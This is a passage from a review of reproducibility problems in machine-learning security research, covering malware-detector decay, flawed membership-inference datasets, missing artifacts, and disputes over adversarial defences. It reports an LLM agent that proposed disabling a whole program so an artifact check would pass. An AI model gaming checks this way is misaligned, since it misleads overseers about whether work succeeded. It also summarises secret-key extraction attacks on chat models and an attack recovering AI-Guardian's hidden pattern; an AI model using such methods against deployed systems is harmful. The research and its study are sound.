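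The choice of years also matters. Chow and colleagues trained the MalScan detector on one year of the Transcendent dataset and tested it on the next. On the first three pairs of years, its AUT was between 0.42 and 0.53, and Drebin beat it each time, twice easily and once by a smaller margin. On the last pair, MalScan's AUT was 0.83 and it beat Drebin. They call this temporal luck and recommend reporting the average and spread over several pairs.

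An app's recorded date may be wrong. Many researchers use the creation date stored in the app's file, which attackers can change and newer development tools leave out. Old malware also reappears years later, so a dataset sorted by creation date can leave out threats that people still face. Pendlebury and colleagues used creation dates, but checked about 25,000 of them against VirusTotal's records and found that they matched. Chow and colleagues recommend using the date an app reached the market instead.

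They also examined 42 Android malware datasets and found that 40 broke at least three of their five recommendations. Most of those recommendations were new, so the result is better evidence that researchers easily overlook such details than that they were careless.

### Recent measurements of decay

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) made the longest measurement, using *LAMDA*, a dataset of just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with none from 2015. They trained four standard classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014. The best, LightGBM, had an F1 score of 97.5% on unseen apps from those two years, 59.5% on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 47.2% on apps from 2018 onwards.

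The F1 scores exaggerate the decay if malware is rarer in the later data, as it is in some years of LAMDA. Recall doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the malware. LightGBM missed under 2% of the malware at first, then 50.5% and finally 64.1%. It rarely flagged harmless apps in any period, so its owner might not have noticed that anything was wrong.

Scores fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, partly recovered from 2019 to 2022, and fell again from 2023 to 2024. On APIGraph, the same method's score fell from 86.0% to 66.8% and then stayed at about 68%. So no single figure for how long a malware detector lasts will hold across datasets. Results for the most recent years are also the least certain, because few new samples are available. *TIF* (2025), which uses AUT to measure how detectors age, stops at June 2025 because AndroZoo was adding fewer than 15 new malicious apps a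 month that year.

Three papers from 2026 report decay in older detectors while proposing new ones. *Moirae* tests Android detectors trained on apps from 2011 to 2016. *MARD* includes one of the same detectors, CL-Malware, which is designed to update itself with newly labelled apps. *AsmRAG* covers a shorter period and includes EMBER, a Windows malware detector.

| Detector | Measure | Earlier result | Later result | Source |
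|---|---|---|---|---|
| DroidEvolver | F1 | 91.7% (2017) | 60.2% (2021) | *Moirae* |
| CL-Malware | Accuracy | 92.5% (2017) | 61.5% (2021) | *Moirae* |
| CL-Malware | F1 | about 90% (2017–2019) | 71.0% (2021) | *MARD* |
| EMBER | F1 | 94.8% (mid-2023) | 90.5% (second half of 2024) | *AsmRAG* |

People who propose a new detector have some interest in making the old ones look bad, and the set-up matters a lot. CL-Malware's accuracy in 2021 was 61.5% in one paper and 71.4% in the other. Still, every detector in the table got worse, including EMBER, which lost only about four points over roughly 18 months.

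The new detectors, which use AI agents or language models, appear to decay much less. Moirae's accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% from 2017 to 2021 without any training on labelled apps. But a language model released in the past few years was probably trained on a lot of text written after 2021, possibly including reports on the malware in the test. That would be temporal snooping, even though the designers never trained on later apps.

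Evertz and colleagues call this data leakage, and consider it likely when the test data was public before the model's training period ended. In their experiment, including 20% of the test data in a model's further training raised its F1 score by about 0.08 to 0.11. A convincing test of Moirae would use malware that appeared after its language model was trained.

### What retraining can and can't repair

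Retraining the detector on new apps is the obvious remedy for drift, but it requires labels for those apps. *DRMD* cites estimates that up to 10,000 apps reach Google Play each day and that an average company can manually review about 80 samples a day.

A modest amount of labelling recovered much of Drebin's lost performance when Pendlebury and colleagues compared several labelling budgets over their 24 test months. Without retraining, Drebin had an AUT of 0.58. Labelling the 709 apps (1%) that the detector was least sure about raised it to 0.71. Labelling 10% raised it to 0.80, and labelling all 71,988 raised it only to 0.82. At 80 apps a day, labelling 1% would take about nine days, while labelling everything would take 900 days, longer than the test period.

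Even full retraining left Drebin well below the 0.91 it scored under cross-validation. The extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), warns that retrained classifiers may still perform unevenly over time. MARD's results for CL-Malware fit this, since its updates seem to have delayed the decline by a couple of years but not prevented it. A detector's score is therefore best read together with its date and how much labelling its owner can do.

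### Privacy attacks that could succeed by telling dates apart

The date of the data can also make an attack look stronger than it is, as happened with membership inference attacks on language models. Researchers call texts in a model's training data members and all other texts non-members.

Ideally, researchers would choose at random which texts to include in training, train the model, and test whether the attack can tell the included texts from the excluded ones. Training a large language model just for this is too expensive, so from 2023 researchers instead took likely members from sources that developers commonly use for training, and non-members that appeared in the same sources after the model's training data ended. The WikiMIA dataset, for example, contains Wikipedia text about events from before and after early 2023.

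One attack on the model LLaMA-30B had an AUC of 0.74 on WikiMIA. The AUC is the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen member (a text from the training data) a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The members in WikiMIA are older than the non-members, so an attack could reach 0.74 by detecting the age of the text, even if the model had memorized little of its training data.

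In *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) exposed the problem by training a control classifier to separate members from non-members using only how often each word appears. The classifier doesn't use the language model, so it can't detect what the model memorized. If it does better than chance, the two groups of texts must differ in the words they use.

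The control had an AUC of about 0.99 on WikiMIA, far higher than the attack's. The words that helped it most included "2014", "2022" and "2023". It also beat guessing on the other five collections that Meeus and colleagues tested, though only slightly on some. At least ten new attacks had been evaluated on data of this kind. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), released in the same week, independently reached the same conclusion. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) had already warned about accidental differences between the groups.

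Meeus had helped build one of the flawed datasets from Project Gutenberg books. Its creators had tried to prevent the problem by matching the books' original publication years. The control still separated the groups almost perfectly, because Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text it adds to each book. Removing the first and last 10% of every book only reduced the AUC to 0.89. The books put online later contained less old-fashioned formatting and fewer offensive words.

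If a control beats an attack on a dataset, researchers can't use that dataset to tell whether the attack works. Meeus and colleagues therefore ran 11 attacks on the model Pythia, whose developers had set aside random test texts before training. On these texts the control did little better than guessing, as it should, and so did the attacks, with AUCs between about 0.47 and 0.54.

The attacks can still detect some training data under favourable conditions. The best attack reached an AUC of 0.70 on another model, whose developers had inserted unusual made-up passages into its training data 1,000 times each. The results on Pythia may understate the risk, because many of the texts treated as non-members share long passages with the training data.

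Removing those overlaps can bring back the original flaw. In one dataset, researchers removed every non-member that shared more than 20% of its seven-word sequences with the training data. The remaining non-members were unusual enough for the control to reach an AUC of 0.78 on medical papers and 0.86 on computer code. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) matches members and non-members by date, text quality and wording. It also includes a deliberately mismatched version, so researchers can measure how much of an attack's success comes from the mismatch.

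Meeus and colleagues point out that other researchers used the flawed datasets to test defences, including methods for making a model forget part of its training data. An attack that mainly detects dates would still label an old text as training data after the model had forgotten it, so a forgetting method that worked would appear to have failed.

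## Missing code, data and trained models

Meeus and colleagues could expose the flaw in WikiMIA because the dataset was public, so anyone could run a simple control on it. Many other security results come without the data, code or trained model, which makes such checks difficult or impossible.

### What each missing item prevents

A white-box test requires the model's weights. If the designers release only their training code, an outsider can train a new copy of the defended model, but training involves random choices, so the copy will differ from the original. The designers can then answer a successful attack by saying it broke only the copy. Tramèr and colleagues ruled out that reply for ensemble diversity by attacking the designers' own trained model. Retraining can also take a lot of computation, especially with adversarial training, which has to attack the training images repeatedly.

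Without the code, an outsider has to rebuild the defence from its written description. If the rebuilt version fails, the defence may be weak, the description may leave out something important, or the outsider may have made a mistake. The designers can always blame the outsider, who has no easy way to prove them wrong. Benzel (2023), in *Security and Privacy Research Artifacts*, calls re-implementation tedious and error-prone. Some faults also exist only in the code. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke used a standard attack with a missing step, an omission that nobody could have discovered from the paper's text.

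Without the data, nobody can check how the designers divided it into training and test sets. The same app might appear in both, or the training set might contain malware newer than the test period.

Missing artifacts also distort the record of which defences have failed, because attackers choose defences they can run. AutoAdvExBench started from defences with public code, and Abad and colleagues needed working code for their re-test. A defence whose designers released nothing is much less likely to be listed as broken, so its absence from such lists is little evidence that it is strong.

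Even well-known defences can be hard to obtain. *Landseer* (2026), which tried to combine published defences, found no public artifact for a 2015 defence by Papernot and colleagues, apparently defensive distillation. It could not reproduce a 2019 defence as released because that defence depended on an outdated version of Nvidia's software for graphics processors. It also could not repeat the CIFAR-10 results of a 2017 defence because files were missing.

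### From 744 papers to 59

Olszewski and colleagues measured how often code, data and trained models are missing. They examined all 744 papers published at four leading security conferences from 2013 to 2022 that trained a machine learning model and reported a result for it. The papers cover security tools such as malware detectors, as well as ways to attack and defend models. Two people reviewed each paper. When a paper had no link to its code, the team searched the web and the authors' own sites.

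They then tried to run the code they had found, spending at most one hour per artifact on set-up and debugging and at most ten hours on training. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure. The study took more than eight person-years.

| Stage | Papers | Share of previous stage | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 744 | – | 100% |
| Code available | 298 | 40% | 40% |
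| Code ran | about 132 | 44% | 18% |
| Code gave the stated results | 59 | 45% | 8% |

(The outcomes listed for each conference add up to one more than its number of artifacts, so the last two rows may be off by a few.)

Each stage eliminates more than half of the remaining papers, so releasing code would solve only part of the problem. If all 744 papers had come with code of the same quality as the code that was released, the code for about 150 would have reproduced the stated results.

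Of the artifacts that ran but didn't reproduce their paper's results, only 11 gave clearly different numbers. Most of the others lacked files or settings, or didn't output the results reported in the paper. For example, one paper reported better performance, but its program printed only "DONE!".

The most common problem was outdated software packages. Some code from as late as 2022 required a version of TensorFlow that the usual installation tool no longer offered. Carlini and colleagues ran into similar problems when they built AutoAdvExBench, and they also found that instructions for training a model were missing. In the 2023 study, 13% of artifacts had no instructions beyond a title. One of these contained more than 70 files, and its authors had disabled every line of the main program. Another artifact had excellent instructions but no data, and collecting the data again required a $1,000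 oscilloscope.

Only 17% of the artifacts included a trained model, or about 50 models for 744 papers, so nobody can run a white-box test on the original model for the great majority of these results. Only 22% of the artifacts fixed the division into training and test data, so in most cases someone rerunning the code might not be using the same test set. The papers often lacked the detail to fill these gaps. Only 312 fully described the model's settings, such as the number of layers, and 267 didn't describe them at all.

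In about 36% of the papers, researchers collected their own data and did not make it available. They gave no reason in 243 of these 269 cases.

The one-hour limit probably makes the code look somewhat worse than a determined attacker would find it. But Carlini and colleagues allowed a few hours per defence, and the vast majority of their 211 still didn't run. The ten-hour training limit is a more serious restriction, because some models need months. Olszewski and colleagues also always recorded the most favourable result they got, which has the opposite effect. The 8% figure is therefore the share of results that a competent stranger could confirm years later with modest effort, and the other 92% of papers aren't necessarily wrong.

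Code sharing has become much more common. *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, a 2025 follow-up by Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, covers 2,009 papers on all security topics from four other conferences. The share of papers with code rose from 3% in 2013 to 50% in 2023, and the share whose code ran rose from under 1% to 21%. About 80% of the backdoor defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed came with code.

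Over the whole eleven years, however, only 29% of the 2,009 papers had artifacts, and 35% of those artifacts ran. The review's main finding is that 3.9% of papers came with a reproducible artifact. This appears to count code that ran and was designed to output the paper's results, whether or not the numbers matched, so the share with confirmed results may be lower. Of the 324 machine learning papers in the collection, 36% had artifacts, and 39% of those artifacts ran, which is slightly worse than in the 2023 study.

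### Target models that researchers train for themselves

For some attacks, it seems researchers had published no target models. In *SECURITYNET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) collected 910 image classifiers with publicly downloadable weights from model libraries, a data science competition site and four years of papers from ten leading conferences in security, machine learning and computer vision. Of these, 245 came from research on trustworthy machine learning, mostly on adversarial examples. Zhang, Li and colleagues found no published target models for membership inference or for model stealing, in which an attacker queries a model and trains an imitation on its answers.

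The search covered only image classifiers, and for the machine learning and vision conferences it relied on keyword searches of the code-sharing site GitHub, so it may have missed a few models. But in the main papers on both attacks, the researchers also trained the target models themselves before attacking them.

Such targets tend to perform poorly. In well-known papers on the two attacks, target models averaged 69.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 78.5% for the public models Zhang and colleagues collected. In a more recent paper, the target's accuracy was 20%. Security researchers focus on the attack and usually train the target with one configuration, whereas people who publish a model as a benchmark try many.

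The quality of the target model can change the conclusion. More accurate models were harder to steal among the high-quality public models, but easier to steal among the weaker models from security research. Some of the weak models were also less vulnerable to membership inference than good models with a similar degree of overfitting (the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data). A defence tested on a weak target could therefore appear to protect privacy when the target was just a bad classifier.

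A related problem is that backdoor detectors can raise false alarms. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a possible trigger for every class, flagged 20.9% of the public CIFAR-10 models and 13.7% of those trained on a dataset of house numbers. Zhang and colleagues assumed that nobody had planted backdoors in these models, and they judged the alarms to be false after inspecting the supposed triggers by eye. A company that used Neural Cleanse to screen downloaded models would reject about one good CIFAR-10 model in five. STRIP and NEO, which look for suspicious inputs instead of suspicious models, raised no false alarms on these datasets.

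Researchers sometimes have a good reason to train their own target model. To test membership inference, they need to know exactly which records were in the training data, and many public models don't come with that information. But this doesn't explain why they don't release the weights afterwards.

### Whether artifact committees help

Security conferences have tried to use artifact evaluation to reduce the number of papers with missing code, data and trained models. The evidence that this works is mixed, partly because the studies are weaker than they appear.

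In their 2023 study, Olszewski and colleagues compared the share of papers with code before and after 2020, when USENIX Security set up its committee. They used a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the data to measure how often chance alone produces a larger difference than the real one. This happened in 6.8% of shuffles ($p = 0.068$), so they concluded that the difference was not statistically significant.

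That conclusion is right as far as it goes, but the test could hardly have found an effect. Three of the four conferences had no committee during those years. The description also suggests that the researchers shuffled ten yearly figures between a group of seven years and a group of three, which can happen in only

$$\binom{10}{3}=120$$

ways. Even if the three years after the change had the highest shares of all, the $p$-value would be about $1/120$, or 0.008. Olszewski and colleagues wanted a value below 0.005 before they would speak of significance, and no data could have produced one. A low value wouldn't have proved much either, because code sharing was rising anyway.

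The 2025 follow-up had a better comparison. Two of its four conferences, ACSAC and WiSec, had introduced committees in 2017. At ACSAC, artifacts that had gone through the committee were more likely to run than others, by 7 to 54 percentage points (95% confidence interval). At WiSec the interval was −18 to 27 points, so there may have been no benefit.

Olszewski and colleagues attribute this to how the committees worked. ACSAC's evaluators spent a month going back and forth with the authors, who could fix problems as they came up. WiSec's evaluators tested each artifact as submitted and announced the result. This explanation is plausible, since the kind of fault that stops most code from running is often one the author can repair in minutes once told about it. But the two intervals overlap, and WiSec had far fewer artifacts. Authors also chose whether to submit, and those with tidy code were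 probably more willing to.

A badge also describes the artifact as it was on the day of the evaluation. For the earlier study, Olszewski and colleagues rechecked 19 artifacts from USENIX Security 2022 and agreed with the committee's badges for 15 of them. Most of the disagreements came from packages that had since changed or from files that only the committee had permission to open. In the follow-up, about two thirds of the artifacts with a badge for reproduced results ran, some after small edits, and 24% did not. One artifact with a badge for availability was a link to an empty repository.

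Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) tested this more thoroughly in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*. They took 97 artifacts with the highest badge from ACSAC and the privacy conference PETS, and acted as researchers trying to build on them. They used the published instructions, web searches and AI chatbots, but did not contact the artifacts' authors.

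Twelve of the 97 artifacts had disappeared or lacked essential parts. Another 23 needed hardware or software that most researchers don't have. Of the remaining 62, 43 ran within an hour, and 23 of those took less than ten minutes of active work. Ballon (2026) reports in *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* that three artifacts that had worked during the study stopped working within four months.

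Of the badged artifacts, 44% were usable, or 69% of those that were complete and needed no special equipment. The first figure slightly understates the committees' success, since an artifact that needs a rare machine may work perfectly on one. Badged artifacts still did better than the unselected ones in the larger studies, perhaps partly because better-organised authors apply for badges. Mirkovic and colleagues checked only whether the code ran. Testing a new attack on a defence also requires understanding and changing the code, which is harder.

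Some conferences that used to encourage authors to share their artifacts now require it. USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy* states that the conference will reject a paper, even after provisional acceptance, if its authors don't share their artifacts publicly and permanently. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy only "strongly encouraged" sharing in 2026.

After the change, the number of artifacts evaluated at USENIX Security rose from 142 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, according to *Security Conferences*, a public tally. The number confirmed to run rose from 126 to 204, and the number confirmed to give the paper's results rose from 99 to 150. As a share of all artifacts, confirmed results fell from 70% to 38%. Many authors may have skipped the other checks because only the availability check is compulsory, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean the code got worse.

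It is less clear how much code the mandate made public. ReproDB's *Systems vs. Security* calls mandates the strongest lever available because they more than doubled participation in a single year. *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost* (Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues, 2026) traced artifact links in nearly 9,000 papers since 2000 and found that sharing has risen steadily, but that recent policies did not consistently bring further increases. The two findings are compatible because ReproDB counts only evaluated artifacts, while Vansteenhuyse and colleagues count everything that authors link to. Many of the newly evaluated artifacts may be code that researchers would have posted online anyway.

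The policies seem to have changed where authors keep their code. In the 2023 study, 95% of available artifacts were on GitHub, where the owner can delete or alter them at any time. USENIX no longer accepts GitHub for its availability check and requires an archive that stores files permanently. Vansteenhuyse and colleagues found clear shifts towards such archives when policies changed. Permanent storage matters for testing defences because an attacker needs the version that the designers measured, not one they patched later.

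In *Living Artifacts*, Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) argue that evaluation has improved the availability and quality of artifacts but has not yet led researchers to build on them. They propose letting other people update an artifact as software changes, while keeping the original in an archive. For a defence, researchers could easily try new attacks on the maintained copy, and could compare it with the original to settle any dispute about whether an update had weakened the defence.

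### Language models as artifact checkers

Committees depend on volunteers and receive a growing number of submissions. In *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026) tried to automate part of the work with language models, using the verdicts from the 2023 study as the correct answers.

First, a small model (Llama 3.2, with three billion parameters) processed each paper and its instructions and estimated whether the code would run. Then an agent based on GPT-4o-mini installed the software and tried to run it. On the 126 papers that went through both steps, the system's verdict matched the human one 72.2% of the time. Always answering "does not run" would have been slightly more accurate, because 73.8% of these artifacts did not run. The system predicted that 20 artifacts would run, and was right about nine.

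The first step, which was meant to discard hopeless cases early, contributed almost nothing. It rejected six out of 130 artifacts, and three of those six did run. Heye and colleagues stress that it kept nearly 95% of the artifacts that run, but it also kept about 95% of all artifacts.

The agent was more useful. Working alone on 311 artifacts, it set up 23 (28%) of the 82 that people had run by following the instructions. It also reported success on 46 others. Some of these successes may be real, because an agent can repair an artifact whose instructions don't work. Others may resemble a case during the system's development, when the agent proposed disabling an entire program so that it would run without errors. Heye and colleagues changed the prompt to prevent this.

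Both models were small and several generations old by the time the study appeared, and current agents would do far better at installing software. The disabled program is a more lasting concern, because a stronger agent can also find cleverer ways to make a check pass. One remedy is to ask for evidence that people can inspect. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) presents Artisan, an agent that writes a script to recompute the numbers in a paper's tables. A committee member can read and rerun the script, and if its output doesn't match the table, the paper may contain an error.

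### Hosted models that change or disappear

Many studies of language models test models that run on a company's servers, such as those behind ChatGPT. The researchers never have the weights, and the company can update the model under the same name or withdraw it, so others may be unable to repeat the study even if its code is archived.

Of the 72 papers that Evertz and colleagues reviewed, 53 (73.6%) didn't identify their model precisely enough for anyone to repeat the experiment, and another nine identified it only partly. This was the most common of the nine mistakes the reviewers looked for, and none of the papers discussed it.

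To test whether the model version matters, researchers gave models a secret key, told them not to reveal it, and then made about 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 kinds of attack. One snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts and the next in 16.1%. A defence tested on the first snapshot and re-tested on the second could seem to fail more than three times as often, even though the defence was unchanged. The differences were smaller for other models. The two GPT-4 snapshots had rates of 9.6% and 8.1%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

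In a second experiment, Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a published method for detecting hateful posts. The original paper said only that it used GPT-4. They tried three versions, which detected 82%, 41% and 62% of the hateful posts. These differences somewhat exaggerate the effect of an update, because the second version, which they list elsewhere as GPT-4 Turbo, and the third, GPT-4.1, are sold by OpenAI as separate models. However, a reader who sees only "GPT-4" in a paper can't rule out that it used GPT-4 Turbo.

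Open-weight models avoid some of this, because anyone can keep a copy. But people often run them quantised, with each weight stored in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on a cheaper computer. The next table gives attack success rates from the same secret-key test for two models, each from two distributors, Ollama and TheBloke.

| Model and distributor | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Not quantised |
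|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.4% | 58.2% | 63.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.6% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.9% | 29.6% | 6.6% | 11.2% |

Evertz and colleagues note that heavily quantised models appear more vulnerable. That holds for CodeLlama, but the Ollama version of Llama 2 became less vulnerable, perhaps because the compression left it less able to follow the attacker's instructions. More importantly, two researchers could both report testing "CodeLlama 7B, 4-bit" and get attack success rates of 15.5% and 58.2% if they used versions from different distributors.

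Evertz and colleagues recommend that researchers report the model's exact version, how and when they accessed it, its level of quantisation and the settings for generating text. For open-weight models, they should also give the identifier of the precise set of files. These details take almost no effort to report, and they would explain many apparent contradictions between studies. But even with full details, researchers can't rerun a test on a model that a company has withdrawn. Evertz and colleagues could test only the snapshots that OpenAI still offered. A defence evaluated solely on a withdrawn model is as hard to check as one whose weights were never released. Researchers can guard against this by including at least one open-weight model in their tests.

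Others can check tests on an open-weight model, but results from a small open model may not hold for a large commercial one. Evertz and colleagues found that 34 of the 72 papers drew at least some conclusions that went beyond the models tested, or probably did. Open-weight tests are best used alongside tests on the models that people actually use, which are harder to check.

### Reasons for keeping artifacts back

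Some researchers have good reasons not to publish everything. Of the 269 papers in the 2023 study that withheld data, about 7% cited sensitive data, such as personal information, and about 3% cited proprietary data, such as records of intrusions. The other 90% gave no reason. Similar reasons may apply to some of them, but commercial secrecy probably doesn't explain most, since only 6% of all the papers in the study had links to industry.

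Privacy is the strongest reason to withhold data and sometimes a reason to withhold weights, since a membership inference attack on a hospital's classifier might reveal who its patients were. But it rarely justifies withholding code. The hospital's researchers can publish the training code and a version of the model trained on public scans, which outsiders can then attack. *Towards a Unified Approach of Applied Replicability for Computer Security* (2025) argues more generally that other teams can make meaningful comparisons by repeating a study with different data. It examines two papers that had won awards for their artifacts and finds that exact reproduction was limited even there.

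Property rights are a weaker reason for withholding material when the authors want others to trust a security claim. A company may keep its product secret, but then readers have only its word that the product resists attack. USENIX accepts licences and confidentiality agreements as reasons for withholding part of an artifact if the reviewers find the explanation convincing and the authors release the rest.

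The risk of misuse depends on what the artifact contains. Working attacks on systems in use can do real harm, so the organisers of the Gray Swan contest published only a few of theirs. USENIX also lets authors withhold exploits for unpatched flaws. The argument for withholding defences is much weaker. By Kerckhoffs' principle, a defence should hold even when the attacker knows how it works, so designers who say that publishing their code would help attackers are conceding that their defence may fail this test.

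Released code can also endanger the people who run it. Rani and Rossow (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, scanned 1,388 artifacts from the four leading security conferences and got 132,431 automatic warnings. Of the warnings they reviewed, 44.8% pointed to a plausible security risk. One tool inserted an address typed by the user directly into a system command. This is harmless in a laboratory, but if someone put the tool online, strangers could run their own commands. In the 2025 follow-up, Olszewski and colleagues found an artifact that switched off one of the computer's built-in protections and left it off. These risks are reasons to run research code on an isolated machine and to fix it before reuse, but they hardly justify keeping it secret.

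When an artifact is too sensitive to publish, the authors can place it in an archive that grants access on request. USENIX also lets them submit private material to its committee, whose members must treat it as confidential and delete it afterwards. The committee can confirm that the code gives the stated results, but it does so by rerunning the authors' own experiment, so outsiders still need to test the defence against other attacks.

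## What authors say when asked, and what stays unpublished

When an artifact is missing or a result looks wrong, researchers can ask the people who wrote the paper. They know which version of the code produced the numbers and what they left out for lack of space. Some never answer. Others answer in confidence, and the researchers who asked publish only totals. A few publicly dispute the finding, which lets others check their objections.

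### How much silence leaves open

Arp and colleagues looked for ten common mistakes in 30 security papers, then sent a questionnaire to the 135 authors whose contact details they had. Of these, 49 (36%) replied. Their replies covered 13 of the 30 papers.

Authors who didn't answer the questionnaire may have agreed with the criticism, resented it or never seen it. Some of the papers were several years old, and authors change jobs and email addresses. Olszewski and colleagues had the same problem when they asked for code that authors offered only on request. They never got access for about 1% of the 744 papers they studied, in some cases after months of waiting.

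All the authors who replied to Arp and colleagues agreed that their own paper might suffer from at least one of the mistakes. It would be easy to conclude that authors in general accept the criticism, but the replies don't go that far. Suppose there are $n$ papers, the authors of $r$ of them reply, and those of $a$ papers accept at least one mistake. The share $p$ of all the papers whose authors would accept one then lies in the range

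$$\frac{a}{n}\;\le\;p\;\le\;\frac{a+(n-r)}{n}.$$

Here $n=30$ and both $r$ and $a$ are 13, so the share is anywhere from 43% to 100%. It would be 43% if the authors rejected every criticism of the 17 papers that drew no reply, and 100% if they accepted at least one for each paper. The true share is probably nearer the upper end, because the reviewers had found at least three mistakes in every paper. That estimate relies on trusting the reviewers, since the survey provides no evidence about those 17 papers. Only more replies would narrow the range. If five more papers had drawn replies that accepted a mistake, the range would have been 60% to 100%.

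The replies were also clustered by paper. An average of 4.5 authors per paper were contacted. If each had decided independently, with a 36% chance of replying, a typical paper would have had about a 13% chance of getting no reply, and around four of the 30 papers would have had none. In fact, 17 had none. Co-authors apparently tended to reply together or not at all, so the 49 replies provide much less evidence than 49 independent opinions would.

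### What the respondents accepted

For each mistake, the authors rated three statements on a five-point scale: that it might affect their own paper, that it is frequent in security research, and that it is easy to avoid. On average, they thought 2.77 of the ten mistakes might be present in their own work. Their agreement with the findings averaged 63% and varied by mistake and research area.

The respondents agreed most (92%) that researchers often test systems only in the laboratory, and next most (77%) that they often commit the base rate fallacy, forgetting how rare attacks are when judging a detector's alarms. The respondents were less sure that the problems are easy to avoid. Only two seemed easy to avoid to a majority (62%): unsuitable performance measures and settings chosen with the help of the test data.

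When asked whether data snooping is easy to avoid, 44% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. Arp and colleagues take this to mean that researchers lack a shared understanding of the term. A neutral answer may also be reasonable, because their definition covers both mixing old and new samples, which is easy to prevent, and benefiting from what earlier papers revealed about a well-known dataset, which is harder to prevent.

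Agreeing that a mistake "might" affect a paper is a mild admission, because an author can accept that a dataset was somewhat unrepresentative and still believe the main result holds.

The disagreements would be more useful to other researchers. The reviewers worked only from the papers and their artifacts, and they marked a possible mistake as unclear when a description lacked detail. For example, a paper might not explain whether its authors had split the data before or after rescaling it. The authors could settle that in one sentence, and anyone with the code could check their answer. But Arp and colleagues anonymised all the responses to protect privacy and encourage open discussion, so outsiders can't match an objection to a paper.

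Their appendix adds a chart of how strongly respondents agreed about each mistake, and details of consent and data protection. It contains no individual answers and no breakdown by paper. Leaving these out was reasonable, because even a breakdown by topic would have identified some authors. Steganography, online scams, game bots and ad blocking each had only one paper among the 30. Three of the survey's authors had also written one of the 30 papers, *TESSERACT*, and readers can't tell whether they are among the 49.

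Security researchers normally withhold the answers they collect. Hamm, Harborth and Pape (2019), in *A Systematic Analysis of User Evaluations in Security Research*, examined studies in which security researchers had questioned or tested people. Olszewski and colleagues, citing this work, report that none of the 61 studies had released its full response data.

### Four disputes in public

Public disputes are better documented. The next table compares four that each began when someone published an attack on a named defence.

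| Defence | Code available to the attackers | Where the designers' reply appeared | What came next | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Guardian (2023) | Yes, with trained models | Summarised in the attack paper | No revision reported | – |
| Sabre (2024) | Yes | Quoted in the attack paper | Several revisions | The attacker, who broke them |
| Glaze (2023) | No, only the finished program | The designers' website | Version 2.1 | The designers |
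| Ensemble everything everywhere (2024) | A demonstration version | A paper by one designer | Results for a larger, unreleased model | The same designer |

Carlini wrote or co-wrote all four attacks, so the cases are a poor guide to how designers usually react. They better show which kinds of disagreement a reply can resolve.

AI-Guardian caused the least argument. Its server stored a secret pattern and laid it over every image before classification. The designers had trained the network to give shuffled labels when the pattern was present, and the server then unshuffled them. If an attacker had the network but not the pattern, the altered images they produced were supposed to fail on the server. The designers argued that getting the pattern would require hacking the server.

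Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, used ordinary queries to find which pixels the defence's pattern covers. He changed one pixel at a time, and if the model's scores stayed exactly the same, the pattern covered that pixel. This takes 785 queries for an image of a handwritten digit. He then recovered the shuffled labels and the pattern itself in two further steps. GPT-4 wrote all the attack code on his instructions.

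Carlini started with a copy of the defence rebuilt from the paper's description. The designers then released their code, and he ran the final test on their own trained models. His attack made the model give a label of his choice 92% of the time and reduced its accuracy to 0%. In his summary he gives the remaining robustness as 8%, apparently counting the attempts that didn't produce the chosen label. The designers discussed the defence with him, commented on drafts and acknowledged that the attack worked.

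They could still have objected that a real service might return only a final label, without the scores the attack needs. Such an objection is easy to resolve when the original paper states its threat model. If that threat model included access to scores, as Carlini says it did, the attack breaks the defence, and hiding the scores is a different defence that needs its own test.

### A mistake in the attack

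In the dispute over the defence "Ensemble everything everywhere", the attackers made the error. The defence classifies an image at several resolutions, using several layers of a network, and combines the answers. In November 2024, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, by Jie Zhang and three colleagues, reported that an adaptive attack reduced the defence's robust accuracy to nearly zero.

Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's two designers, tried to reproduce the attack with his own code, which tracked the size of every change, and got different results. He then read the attackers' code, which was in a private repository. Fort explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) that the attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round could change every colour value by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. But each round measured this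 limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the changes added up. The largest change was about 16 after two rounds and 31 after four, and could reach 160 after twenty, by which point the image is mostly noise.

Zhang confirmed the error by email on 10 December, and Tramèr, the senior author, apologised publicly two days later. In their corrected paper, they acknowledge the bug, thank Fort for finding it, and report robust accuracies of 11% and 14% on the two datasets. The correction changed the numbers substantially, but the attackers still conclude that the defence is not robust.

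Fort disagrees about how weak it is. He measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 with changes kept within the limit, using a much larger ensemble than the demonstration version the attackers had tested. The two results concern different models, so they don't contradict each other. The attackers point out that the larger models were never released, so nobody else can try a stronger attack on them. Fort designed the defence himself, and his figure remains an upper bound until someone else can test those models.

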